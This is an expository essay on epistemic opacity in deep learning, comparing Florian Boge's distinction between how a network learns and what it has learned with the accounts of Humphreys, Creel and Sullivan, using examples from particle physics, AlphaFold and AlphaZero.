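# Florian Boge on deep learning opacity, compared with Humphreys, Creel and Sullivan

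## Epistemic opacity before deep learning: Humphreys' definition

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who sees its inputs and outputs but does not know everything that matters about how the inputs lead to the outputs. Philosophers first discussed epistemic opacity in connection with computer simulations. The debate has since spread to deep neural networks, which scientists use to sort particle collisions, forecast weather and predict the structure of molecules.

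One such network, AlphaFold2, predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. Experimenters had established roughly 300,000 protein structures, and AlphaFold2 has added more than 200 million predicted ones. Florian Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that these predictions do not settle why a protein folds as it does. Can scientists still understand the world with a model they cannot follow?

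Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition of epistemic opacity that later authors usually start from, and argued that science now depends on computations no human can check. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replied that transparency comes in three forms and that scientists can often achieve one of them when they cannot achieve full transparency. Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, holds that missing evidence about how a model connects to the world limits understanding more than opacity does. Boge (2022) thinks this does not go far enough, because with deep learning it can be unclear what a network has learned as well as how it learned it.

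### What a deep neural network is

A deep neural network is a function built from many layers of simple units, with numerical parameters that a training procedure automatically adjusts to fit data. Boge has explained the idea using a very small (and not yet deep) network, in work that includes *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, which he wrote with Paul Grünke in 2019. The network computes "exclusive or", a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

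Between the two inputs and the single output sits a "hidden" layer of two units. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called a bias. If the total is negative, the unit passes on zero; otherwise it passes on the total. The output unit then forms a weighted sum of what it receives and adds a bias of its own. In symbols,

h = Wx + c,  y = w · max{0, h} + b,

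where x is the pair of inputs, W holds four weights, c two biases, w two more weights and b the last bias. That makes nine parameters. One choice that works sets all four entries of W to 1, c to (0, −1), w to (1, −2) and b to 0:

| Inputs | Hidden totals | Passed on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

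With a little effort, one can see what the units are doing. The left hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the right hidden unit responds only when both are. The output unit subtracts the right unit's value twice from the count, which cancels it in the last row.

A program, rather than a person, finds the nine parameters through training. It starts from some initial values, compares the output y with the correct answer t, and computes a "loss" that measures the error, for instance L = ½(y − t)². An algorithm called backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If θ stands for all the parameters and ε for a small step size, the program replaces θ with θ − ε∇L, which moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for many rounds, sometimes tens of thousands. The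 scientist chooses the layout of the network, the loss, the step size and the data.

Networks of scientific interest are far larger. Boge and Grünke discuss one from 2014 that separates signs of hypothetical Higgs bosons from ordinary collision debris. It has five hidden layers of 300 units each, which gives on the order of 10¹² paths along which information can travel. Buijsman and Durán (2024) note in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that the largest networks have trillions of weights. Nobody can directly monitor how these weights are adjusted.

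Sullivan separates how a model works from what it lets scientists understand about its target phenomenon, the part of the world that they use it to predict or explain. An engineer with unlimited patience could trace every multiplication inside AlphaFold2 and still not know what physically drives a protein to fold. Humphreys' definition concerns knowledge of the model's workings. The claim that a gap in that knowledge carries over to knowledge of the world needs an argument.

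### The definition and its parts

Humphreys was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that computer simulation raises few if any new problems for philosophy. He replied that computation pushes humans away from the centre of science. People now have to evaluate methods that exceed their abilities, a situation he called the "anthropocentric predicament". Opacity is its first symptom. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process.

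Humphreys applies the term "opaque" to a process, namely the computation that leads from the abstract model underlying a simulation to its output. This computation can be opaque even to a physicist who knows the model's equations by heart and reads the output without difficulty.

Opacity is also relative to an agent. Boge and Grünke give an example from outside computing. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams without rigorous justification, and Freeman Dyson supplied the proofs, which Feynman privately admitted he had never thoroughly understood. The proofs were therefore opaque to Feynman but not to Dyson. Humphreys meant "agent" to include non-human agents, though Boge and Grünke consider only humans.

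The definition refers to a particular time, so a process that is opaque now may not be opaque later. Humphreys thought that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity between model and application would disappear. Some later users of the term also add a time limit. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the term to current AI systems and takes it to mean that the responsible decision-maker cannot survey the steps in a timely manner. Humphreys' wording contains no such condition, although he cites the speed of computation as one reason people cannot follow it.

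The word "all" makes the standard strict, since a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. Read literally, the definition does not allow for degrees. Buijsman and Durán quote it and then describe machine learning models as having a high degree of opacity, which the definition does not strictly allow. Humphreys recognized this limitation and remarked that readers could construct notions of partial and full opacity for themselves.

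The definition therefore depends mostly on what "epistemically relevant" means, and Humphreys says little about this. He writes that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. One reader of a mathematical proof may regard a certain step as an essential part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to need stating. Philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and display to know that the display is accurate. Boge and Grünke propose that a piece of information is relevant only if it helps to justify accepting the output for some purpose, or gives insight into how the process gets from input to output. Juan Durán, whom they cite, counts only what justifies the results. A well-tested network is therefore much less opaque by his criterion than by one that also includes insight. Much of the later disagreement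 about deep learning can be read as disagreement about what counts as relevant.

### Essential opacity, and transparency as inspectable steps

In the same paper Humphreys adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. He regarded this as new, since before the 1940s theoretical science could not automate the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible. Humphreys insisted that the opacity of computing has a very different source from the division of labour in large collaborations, which had already produced results that no single member fully understood.

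In his earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) used a single notion of opacity. He described the traditional kind of transparency as being able to break up what happens between a model's input and output into "modular steps", each using a method that is acceptable both by itself and together with the rest. This is more demanding in one respect than the 2009 wording, because a list of elements does not show how they work together, though Creel treats the two accounts as equivalent. Where opacity cannot be removed, Humphreys recommended that computational science stop insisting on transparency and improve its models by trial and error.

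In the book, Humphreys also briefly discusses neural networks. He attributes their opacity to the lack of an explicit algorithm, at a level people can grasp, that links inputs to outputs, and to the inscrutability of the trained hidden units. Boge and Grünke reply that nothing is missing at the level of the program, since every operation of the network and its training follows a written rule. Both points seem right. In the exclusive-or network, the nine numbers completely determine the output, but the rule "count the ones and cancel if there are two" is not written anywhere among them. A reader has to work it out, and nobody knows how to do that in full for a network with millions of weights.

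### How deep the opacity goes, and where it comes from

Boge and Grünke add a third depth to Humphreys' two. They write the definitions in logical notation, with R(i, X, t) for "information i about the process is relevant to X at t" and K(X, i, t) for "X knows i at t". Simplified, with their condition on the agent's nature moved into words, the scheme looks like this:

| Depth | Condition | Core formula | Possible example |
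|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | X lacks some relevant information at t | ∃i (R ∧ ¬K) | A simulation whose manual X has not read |
| Essentially opaque | The same is true at every time, given X's nature | ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K) | A hundred million lines of machine code, if every line is relevant |
| Fundamentally opaque | The same is true of every agent, whatever its nature | ∀X ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K) | Exact particle velocities in Bohmian quantum theory, which exist but which no experiment can reveal |

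The formulas replace Humphreys' "impossible" with "never happens". The stated defence is that whatever is impossible never happens, but some things that never happen are still possible. A short program that someone could easily follow but never reads would count as essentially opaque to that person under the formula, and Humphreys surely did not mean that. It is safer to keep his word "impossible".

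Boge and Grünke test for fundamental opacity with Laplace's demon, an imagined intelligence for which nothing would be uncertain. They treat the demon as a human reasoner without limits on speed or memory. It could work through any algorithm, however long, so they count both simulations and the training of networks as opaque only contingently, because of human limits. Humphreys would probably have been impatient with this. In 2009 he dismissed as "philosophical fantasy" the suggestion that a future computer might calculate every state instantly, and he wanted philosophers to attend to what people can do in practice. Boge and Grünke do, however, draw the practical conclusion that if humans differ from the demon only in degree, they can hope to reduce contingent opacity through teamwork, documentation and better tools.

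Besides depth, they distinguish two sources of opacity. One is complexity, which they illustrate with the simulation software of ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. The software chains together models of the collision, the showers of particles that follow and the detector, and around a million lines of code can be relevant to a full simulation. Even so, they think physicists understand it fairly well. The roughly 250,000 lines specific to ATLAS simulations come with some 70,000 lines of comments, automated tests check the components separately and together, and most parts derive from a physical model that somebody understood before programming it. They conclude, against Humphreys, that high-energy physicists go a long way towards meeting his 2004 standard of modular steps.

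The other source of opacity is the method. In training, the program adjusts its own parameters without intervention, and the finished network contains no trace of the stages it went through. Boge and Grünke conclude that this opacity is not purely a matter of complexity. The argument from missing traces is not very strong, because a program can save its parameters after every update. There would then be too many records for a person to follow, which is again a problem of complexity. Boge's later summary gives a better argument, that even in rather small networks that a person could inspect completely, it is not clear at the outset what the individual units contribute.

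Boge repeats the joint paper's conclusion that machine learning does not make science opaque to a new depth, because every depth of opacity can occur without it. For example, manufacturers of measuring instruments only partly understand how their own devices behave, and combining devices adds uncertainty. The joint paper also suggests that the physics behind a network's success might be fundamentally opaque, because no algorithm leads from the output to an explanation. But it points to the same problem in 1885, when Johann Balmer described a pattern of spectral lines with a formula that nobody could explain until quantum theory arrived. Boge's later claim that AI brings a new *dimension* of opacity is consistent with this conclusion about depth, but it is harder to reconcile with the comparison to Balmer.

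### Schelling's model and how-possibly explanation

Both Sullivan and Boge test their views on a much older and simpler model. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Thomas Schelling (1971) asked what residential patterns can result when individuals take into account who their neighbours are in choosing where to live. He deliberately left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, without claiming that either mattered less.

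In the version that Sullivan describes, two types of actor occupy a grid with some empty squares. Each actor wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square. The procedure repeats until nobody moves. An actor with eight neighbours will stay where it is even if five of them are of the other type, yet the board ends up segregated. Other thresholds are possible. Schelling's first worked example uses a line of 35 stars and 35 zeros, each of which wants at least half of its eight nearest neighbours to be like itself.

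The model shows that segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, an account of how a phenomenon could arise, without evidence that it does arise that way. A how-actually explanation identifies what produces the phenomenon, in this case what keeps real cities segregated. Schelling himself warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from an aggregate pattern, and a segregated city is such a pattern. Moving from a how-possibly to a how-actually explanation would take evidence that real people have such preferences and move house because of them, not more runs of the model or closer study of its rules. According to Sullivan, some limited evidence of this kind arrived only with Clark's studies of 1991 and 1992. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

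Schelling's model is about as transparent as a model can be. He first ran it by hand, with coins on a checkerboard, and anyone watching could have known every move. For twenty years, that transparency did not help show whether real neighbourhoods work the same way. The example does not prove that opacity is harmless, because the people who debated the model at least knew which mechanism to look for. For Boge, the model matters because its parts represent things, even though it is unrealistic. Its coins stand for people, its empty squares for vacant houses and its threshold for a preference, whereas the weights of a trained network usually stand for nothing in particular.

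## Boge's view: how a network learns and what it has learned

Boge's 2022 argument begins with this difference between the parts of a trained network and those of an ordinary scientific model. He then separates how a network learns from what it has learned, and ends by warning that deep learning may lead scientists to discoveries they will struggle to understand.

Boge uses "model" to mean the function from inputs to outputs that training produces. People also treat neural networks as crude models of brains, or their training as a model of human learning. Models of those kinds could only help someone understand brains or learning, but the astronomers who used a network called SPINN to find four new pulsars wanted to know about pulsars.

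### Parameters without a meaning

Boge's example of an ordinary mathematical model is the damped oscillator, which one can write as

d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0.

If the equation describes a weight on a spring, X is the weight's position, t is time, γ reflects friction and ω determines how fast the weight swings. The same equation can describe the concentration of a chemical or the size of a population as it settles towards a baseline. The symbols take on new meanings with each use, so a scientist can ask how friction, or whatever γ now represents, affects the system.

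The nine weights and biases of the exclusive-or network, by contrast, do not stand for anything. The network's two inputs could stand for statements that are true or false, or for diodes that are on or off, and the meaning of the output changes to match. In either case, the weights and biases are just the numbers that produce the correct output. Boge calls a model "c-instrumental", with "c" for content, if most of its elements need no assigned meaning for the model to have predictive value.

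Some much older models also fit this description. The Rydberg formula, 1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), gives the wavelengths λ of hydrogen's spectral lines from pairs of whole numbers but, like Balmer's formula, does not explain them. Boge also includes statistical models that scientists fit to data without an underlying theory, although the models' parameters at least describe features of the data, such as the most probable value or a typical width.

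A referee objected that researchers can often say what the parts of a network do. In image classifiers, some units respond to edges and others to colours, so perhaps training gives the network an internal model. Boge replied that models are tools that conscious agents use, and that an internal model that no scientist has constructed "does not really exist". On this view, someone who works out that a hidden unit in the exclusive-or network counts the ones has built a new model with the network's help. This reply protects his claim but makes it weaker than it first sounds, because whether a network is c-instrumental depends on what its users have done with it, and a c-instrumental network may still contain a lot of structure that they could find.

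Boge contrasts c-instrumental models with "r-instrumental" ones, which rely on unrealistic assumptions. Schelling's checkerboard is r-instrumental but can still explain, because its parts represent something. Boge draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon through theories they can reason with, for instance by picturing a process or following causes. Boge concludes that a model must contain representations rich enough to make a mechanism intelligible. Weights and biases do not meet this requirement. A philosopher who thinks reliable prediction is enough for understanding would reject the requirement.

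### Three steps from prediction to understanding

Boge does think that scientists can learn about mechanisms from a network's outputs, if they do three things:

1. Before training, they decide what the inputs and outputs mean.
2. They establish what the trained network represents, given those meanings.
3. They use background knowledge to connect whatever it represents to the mechanisms that produced the data.

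He illustrates this with the search for new particles. In the first step, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider interpret electrical signals from a detector as energy deposits, join the deposits into tracks, and attribute momenta and particle types to the tracks. They also label simulated collisions as "signal" if these contain the particle they are looking for, and as "background" if not.

Second, the physicists train a network to tell the two classes apart. They use its output to help approximate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data would be with and without the new particle. Third, they interpret an excess of signal-like collisions as evidence that the particle exists, which only makes sense given a theory of how it is produced and decays. The network's weights have no meaning at any stage. The physicists explain the result using their own concepts, and Boge worries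 about cases where they lack the right ones.

### How it learns, and what it learned

Boge uses "H-opacity" to mean not knowing how a network changes its function in response to data. He regards it as the same kind of opacity that computer simulations have, because it comes from the complexity of the computation. He uses "W-opacity" to mean not knowing what the network learned, that is, which features of the data drive its success.

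Boge fits w-opacity into Humphreys' definition. The agent can be almost any scientist, including a computer scientist. The process is training, as it is for h-opacity. The unknown elements are features of the data, often complicated combinations of the inputs. Boge considers them epistemically relevant because they account for the predictions and offer the best prospects for understanding the phenomenon.

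Boge's main example is the Higgs network of Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014). In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, they gave networks 21 basic measurements from each simulated collision, such as the momenta of the particles. They also calculated seven further quantities that physicists had devised by hand, mostly "invariant masses", which combine the energies and momenta of several particles to show whether they came from the decay of a single heavier one.

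They then compared a deep network with a shallow one that had a single hidden layer. The scores below are areas under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Network | 21 measurements | 7 calculated quantities | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

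The shallow network did much better when physicists also supplied the calculated quantities. The deep network hardly benefited, presumably because it had already extracted the same information from the raw measurements. Boge reports this explanation as the physicists' conclusion, though Baldi and colleagues wrote only that the scores suggest it. Baldi and colleagues also trained separate networks to compute the seven quantities, with fair accuracy. This shows that networks of this kind can represent the quantities, but not that the classifier did.

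Another comparison in the table supports Boge better. The deep network scored 0.880 on the raw measurements and only 0.800 on the seven quantities, so it must have used something that the physicists' formulas leave out. Baldi and colleagues compared the collisions that different networks selected, and thought the deep network had probably also learned to pick out signals in regions where background dominates. They did not identify the features it used to do this.

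The amount of hidden insight varies with the task. In a second test, on hypothetical supersymmetric particles, the deep network scored 0.872 on the raw measurements and the shallow one scored 0.867. The physicists took this to mean that inventing further quantities for that problem may help little.

Boge also gives a biological example. Researchers working on the first AlphaFold network, which predicted distances between a protein's amino acids, traced which inputs most affected its predictions. For amino acids in direct contact, the most influential inputs involved the local structures those amino acids belonged to. These structures are not plainly visible in the input data, and they are more informative about how a protein folds than a list of distances.

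### A test for two dimensions

Boge proposes a test to show that w-opacity is more than a by-product of h-opacity. Two features of a process's opacity are independent if researchers can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. He compares total opacity to a function O(h, w), where one can hold h fixed and study the effect of changing w, or the reverse. He cites two studies as evidence that researchers address the two separately in practice.

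The first concerns how networks learn. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured what each layer retained as training went on. They used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is what remains once Y is known. For each hidden layer T they tracked I(X; T), its information about the input, and I(T; Y), its information about the correct label.

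In the artificial task, twelve binary inputs represented points on a sphere, giving 4,096 possible patterns, which a mathematical rule sorted into two classes. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, each with 2 to 12 units. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the labels, and the adjustments to the weights had a clear direction. In a much longer second phase, random fluctuations dominated the adjustments, and the layers lost information about the inputs, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe as compression.

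Boge acknowledges that Saxe and colleagues later found that the result depends critically on which non-linear function the units use, so it is not a general law of deep learning. His argument requires only a study that taught researchers something about how certain networks learn while the meaning of the data played no role. In this study, the points on the sphere could have stood for many things.

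In the second study, *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) examine what networks learn. They start with a toy case in which a network separates red points from blue ones that lie inside a circle. The network draws a roughly circular boundary but has no means of discovering that the boundary is a circle. To find out which quantities matter, the researchers remove one from the data and see how much worse a network does. They call this "planing", after the woodworking technique.

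To plane away a particle's mass, for example, they give each collision a weight inversely proportional to how common its mass value is. They weight signal and background separately, so that both have a flat distribution of masses and mass no longer helps to tell them apart. Then they train new networks on the weighted data.

They tried this on simulated collisions that produce an electron and a positron, either through a photon or through a hypothetical heavy particle. In one version of the theory, the heavy particle interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, and only mass distinguishes it from a photon. A deep network scored 0.989 on the original data and 0.494, no better than guessing, after they removed the mass information.

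In the other version, the heavy particle interacts only with left-handed particles, which also changes the directions in which the electron and positron fly off. A simple network without hidden layers still scored 0.627 after mass was removed. Chang and colleagues suspected that this was due to the difference in "rapidity", a measure of motion along the beam, and found that it correlated strongly (0.90) with the simple network's output. After they removed this quantity as well, the simple network scored 0.524 and a deep one 0.532. They had accounted for nearly everything that separated the two classes without examining the networks' weights or following their training.

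So the two studies use different variables, which meets Boge's criterion. But the criterion is fairly easy to meet, and planing tests the original network only indirectly, because the scores after planing come from newly trained networks. Those scores show which information in the data can separate signal from background. We can infer from them what the original network used only if, as Chang and colleagues assume, a deep enough network exploits nearly all the available information. A network that used much less might have relied on different information.

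The two dimensions may be independent only for reasoners with limited abilities. Laplace's demon, an imagined reasoner without such limits, could presumably work out which features mattered from the data and a full record of training, without a second investigation. Boge is concerned with human scientists, so the distinction is still useful to him. He also grants that many methods of explainable AI, which aim to make trained networks easier to understand, reduce both kinds of opacity at once.

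### Four conditions for discovery without understanding

In both particle-physics studies, researchers generated the collisions from theories they already knew. Chang and colleagues could remove mass and rapidity because they had good reason to suspect those quantities. A search for unknown phenomena offers no such list of suspects. Boge expects the gap between discovery and understanding to be most likely under four joint conditions:

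1. Scientists are exploring, without much guidance from theory.
2. They use an unsupervised network, which groups data without labels that people have provided.
3. The network predicts something unexpected.
4. Understanding it requires a radical change of concepts.

The second condition matters because labels reflect ideas about the target phenomenon. When physicists label collisions as "Higgs signal", they already have a theory of what a signal would mean. An unsupervised network can flag collisions as unusual without such a theory. Boge cites Farina and colleagues, who used autoencoders, networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. The autoencoders could pick out anomalous collisions even when the training data contained some, as long as there were not too many.

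Boge draws on history for the fourth condition. Michael Faraday took two decades to fully develop his concept of magnetic lines of force. Niels Bohr made sense of puzzling results about atoms by assuming that electrons could occupy only certain orbits, a step towards a new physics with unfamiliar mathematics. Particle physicists may be in a similar position, since their Standard Model leaves out gravity and dark matter, and many of its favoured extensions have failed. If a network flagged an anomaly that called for a new theory, physicists would have to interpret it using their present concepts, and might get its meaning wrong.

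Boge does not say that this has happened or must happen. The problem could arise under less drastic conditions, and even when all four hold, someone might come up with the right idea, as in the quantum revolution. Much of the difficulty also comes from the fourth condition, because a discovery that requires radically new concepts will be hard to understand however scientists make it. The muon, for example, puzzled physicists although they discovered it without deep learning. W-opacity would add a further difficulty, since physicists might not know which feature of the collisions made them unusual.

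### Teaching people what a network has learned

Boge's pessimism in 2022 rested partly on the premise that scientists express concepts in words. He argued that the networks of the time could not describe the concepts behind the features they had found, which left any translation to the scientists. Recent work on chess challenges this argument, because it suggests that people can sometimes learn from a network without a description.

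Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that strong human players lack. AlphaZero learned chess without any human knowledge of strategy, and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers represented a concept as a vector v, a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search, and looked for the sparsest v such that

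v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines. If v stands for a concept, the preferred line should contain more of it. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers then filtered the candidates in two stages. They first checked whether they could teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that exemplify the concept and testing it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they could not reconstruct these vectors better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games.

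Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
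| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. This is weak evidence that the players had learned the particular concepts, because there were only four of them and nobody practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and concede that the training may simply have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves.

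The method does not produce written descriptions of the concepts it finds. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. A person can follow this plan once it is on the board, but it is much harder to say what it has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. The researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concept, and they add that a truly new concept may need a new word.

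The study therefore doesn't refute Boge's premise about description, but the premise matters less if examples can convey some of what words would. Science is a harder case than chess, though. AlphaZero's search ranks alternative moves, which researchers can then compare, and its strength as a player gives them a standard for correct answers. They have no comparable standard for an unexplained anomaly in collision data. Chess also has no hidden mechanism, so the grandmasters could learn to choose better moves without having to take Boge's third step or explain a natural phenomenon.

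Another chess study suggests that human concepts may be a poor guide to the parts of a network that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Low accuracy shows that a familiar concept is hard to find in a layer, but not what is there instead. The layer need not contain a new concept that anyone could learn.

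### Functional concept proxies

Boge has since moved closer to the idea that networks contain something like concepts. In *Functional concept proxies and the actually smart Hans problem*, Boge (2024) argues that networks are special in science because they can develop "functional concept proxies", substructures that occasionally give a network abilities like those that concepts give human reasoners. "Proxy" is a weaker term than "concept", since a substructure can serve some of a concept's functions without being one.

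The "Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for networks that get the right answers for bad reasons, for instance by using an irrelevant mark in an image. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network may succeed because it has a proxy for a real feature of the data that human researchers have not recognised. Anyone who assumed that an unfamiliar feature must be spurious would then throw away a discovery.

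The 2024 account is compatible with c-instrumentality, because a group of weights can track a feature even though no scientist has given it a meaning. But its emphasis differs from 2022, when Boge called talk of a model inside the network a metaphor and placed the unknown features in the data. The 2024 account also gives researchers something to look for inside the network. The vectors that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero seem like reasonable candidates.

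## Creel's three forms of transparency, and whether deep learning opacity is new

Creel divided the opacity of computing into parts before Boge did. In 2020, she distinguished three things people can know about a complex program: which algorithm it carries out, how the code realises that algorithm, and what happened when a particular machine ran the program. She considers only the opacity that skilled people face when they build and use these systems, and leaves aside corporate secrecy and users' lack of training.

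Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider are among those people. Its detectors register about 600 million collision events each second, and sorting procedures discard all but about 100 of them. When some physicists proposed using deep learning for the sorting, others called the change "a nightmare", because they wanted to be able to check the procedure that discarded their data.

### Algorithm, code and run

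Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a whole program turns inputs into outputs. People can lose it even when they have written every line themselves, as climate modellers sometimes do. A climate model joins sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and modellers have to patch the code as they add components. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, from whom Creel takes the example, call such patches "kludges". A kludge makes the model run, but nobody knows whether it improves the representation of raindrops or sea ice. After enough patches, the model may no longer carry out the tidy algorithm it appears to have.

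Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises an algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps distant galaxies, implemented the same mathematical model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran. Comparing the results exposed coding errors, and the scientists had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the packages agreed. Cosmologists knew what both packages were supposed to compute but had not known about the integration errors.

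Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran, including the hardware and the input data. Balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background are exposed to powerful cosmic rays, which can flip a stored 0 to a 1. Inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal this, so the teams use circuits that resist such flips and repair those that occur. Problems can also come from the input data. Some courts use software that predicts reoffending partly from a person's previous arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the predictions will reflect that bias, even though it is not in the code.

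Creel claims that people can have each form of transparency without the others. Her examples support much of this claim. The cosmologists had functional transparency without structural transparency, and neither form would have protected the telescopes. It is less clear that someone could have structural transparency without functional transparency. Creel suggests that someone could trace every unit's response in a fairly small neural network, and in that sense know how the code works, without knowing why the network classifies images well. But she also says that structural transparency requires understanding how the code brings about the program's result, not just being able to read the code. Anyone who understood that would presumably know a good deal about the algorithm too.

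*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) applies Creel's terms to deep learning. It describes training as transparent as an algorithm and as code, since students in a first machine-learning course often write their own backpropagation. It describes the trained network as opaque as an algorithm and "thus" also in its structure. That inference conflicts with Creel's view that the three forms of transparency are independent, but fits her more demanding description of structural transparency.

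### Creel's objections to Humphreys

Humphreys wanted computations that people can break into acceptable steps, and he cited speed as one obstacle. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Humphreys himself imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step. For a long program, this could take more than a lifetime, and in that case the obstacle is the program's size and complexity rather than the computer's speed.

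Creel also denies that following the steps is enough. Every program consists of steps, and most modern code is already divided into functions with separate tasks. Someone might follow one easy path through a huge program, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and learn almost nothing about the rest. Nobody can follow every path, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Predicting how the program will treat a new input requires knowing how its parts work together. Humphreys expected knowledge of the steps to provide an explicit algorithm as well, but Creel writes that he "does not get two transparencies for the price of one". The small exclusive-or network supports her point, since someone could check all its arithmetic without noticing the rule it follows.

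Creel's remaining objection is to Humphreys's advice about opacity that nobody can remove. Humphreys advised computational scientists to stop insisting on transparency and rely on trial and error. Creel answers that scientists, programmers and the public all want transparency, with good reason. It helps them find artefacts, meaning behaviour that the designers did not expect or want, when there is no other way to check a result. They also need it to explain something by its mechanism, which requires identifying the parts and the causal relations between them.

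This last argument is more convincing for climate models than for deep networks. Some parts of a climate model stand for clouds or ice, so learning how they interact may suggest something about the climate. Someone who knew exactly how a deep network's weights interact would know the network's mechanism, but would still have to find the mechanism behind the phenomenon.

### Does Creel's scheme cover what a network has learned?

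Creel and Boge both divide opacity into parts so that researchers can reduce one part without removing the rest. Creel divides it by level of description, and Boge by whether one is asking how a network learns (h-opacity) or what it has learned (w-opacity). In a footnote to his 2022 article, Boge remarks that h-opacity may involve all three of Creel's forms, depending on who is asking. He does not mention w-opacity there, which suggests that he sees no place for it in her scheme.

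Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, openly make a similar complaint, that Creel concentrates on a system's inner workings and leaves out the information it learns from data. They propose a category of "content opacity" for cases where people can't grasp what a system's information means because of the format it is stored in. People can match the symbols in a rule-based program with things in the world, but they can't do this with the weights of a deep network.

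Two passages in Creel's article count against this reading. In a footnote, she notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Functional transparency covers both, and she encourages readers to subdivide her categories where that helps. She then applies the point to deep networks, arguing that people lack functional transparency because they know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned "algorithm" produces a classification.

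The other passage concerns DeepDream, a Google tool for visualising what an image classifier responds to. Researchers started from random noise and repeatedly had the network pick whichever of two random changes looked more like, say, a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps lifting them. The network had apparently learned to treat arms as evidence of dumbbells, probably because the two often appeared together in its training images. Creel counts this discovery as a gain in run transparency because it revealed something about the training data that the researchers could then correct.

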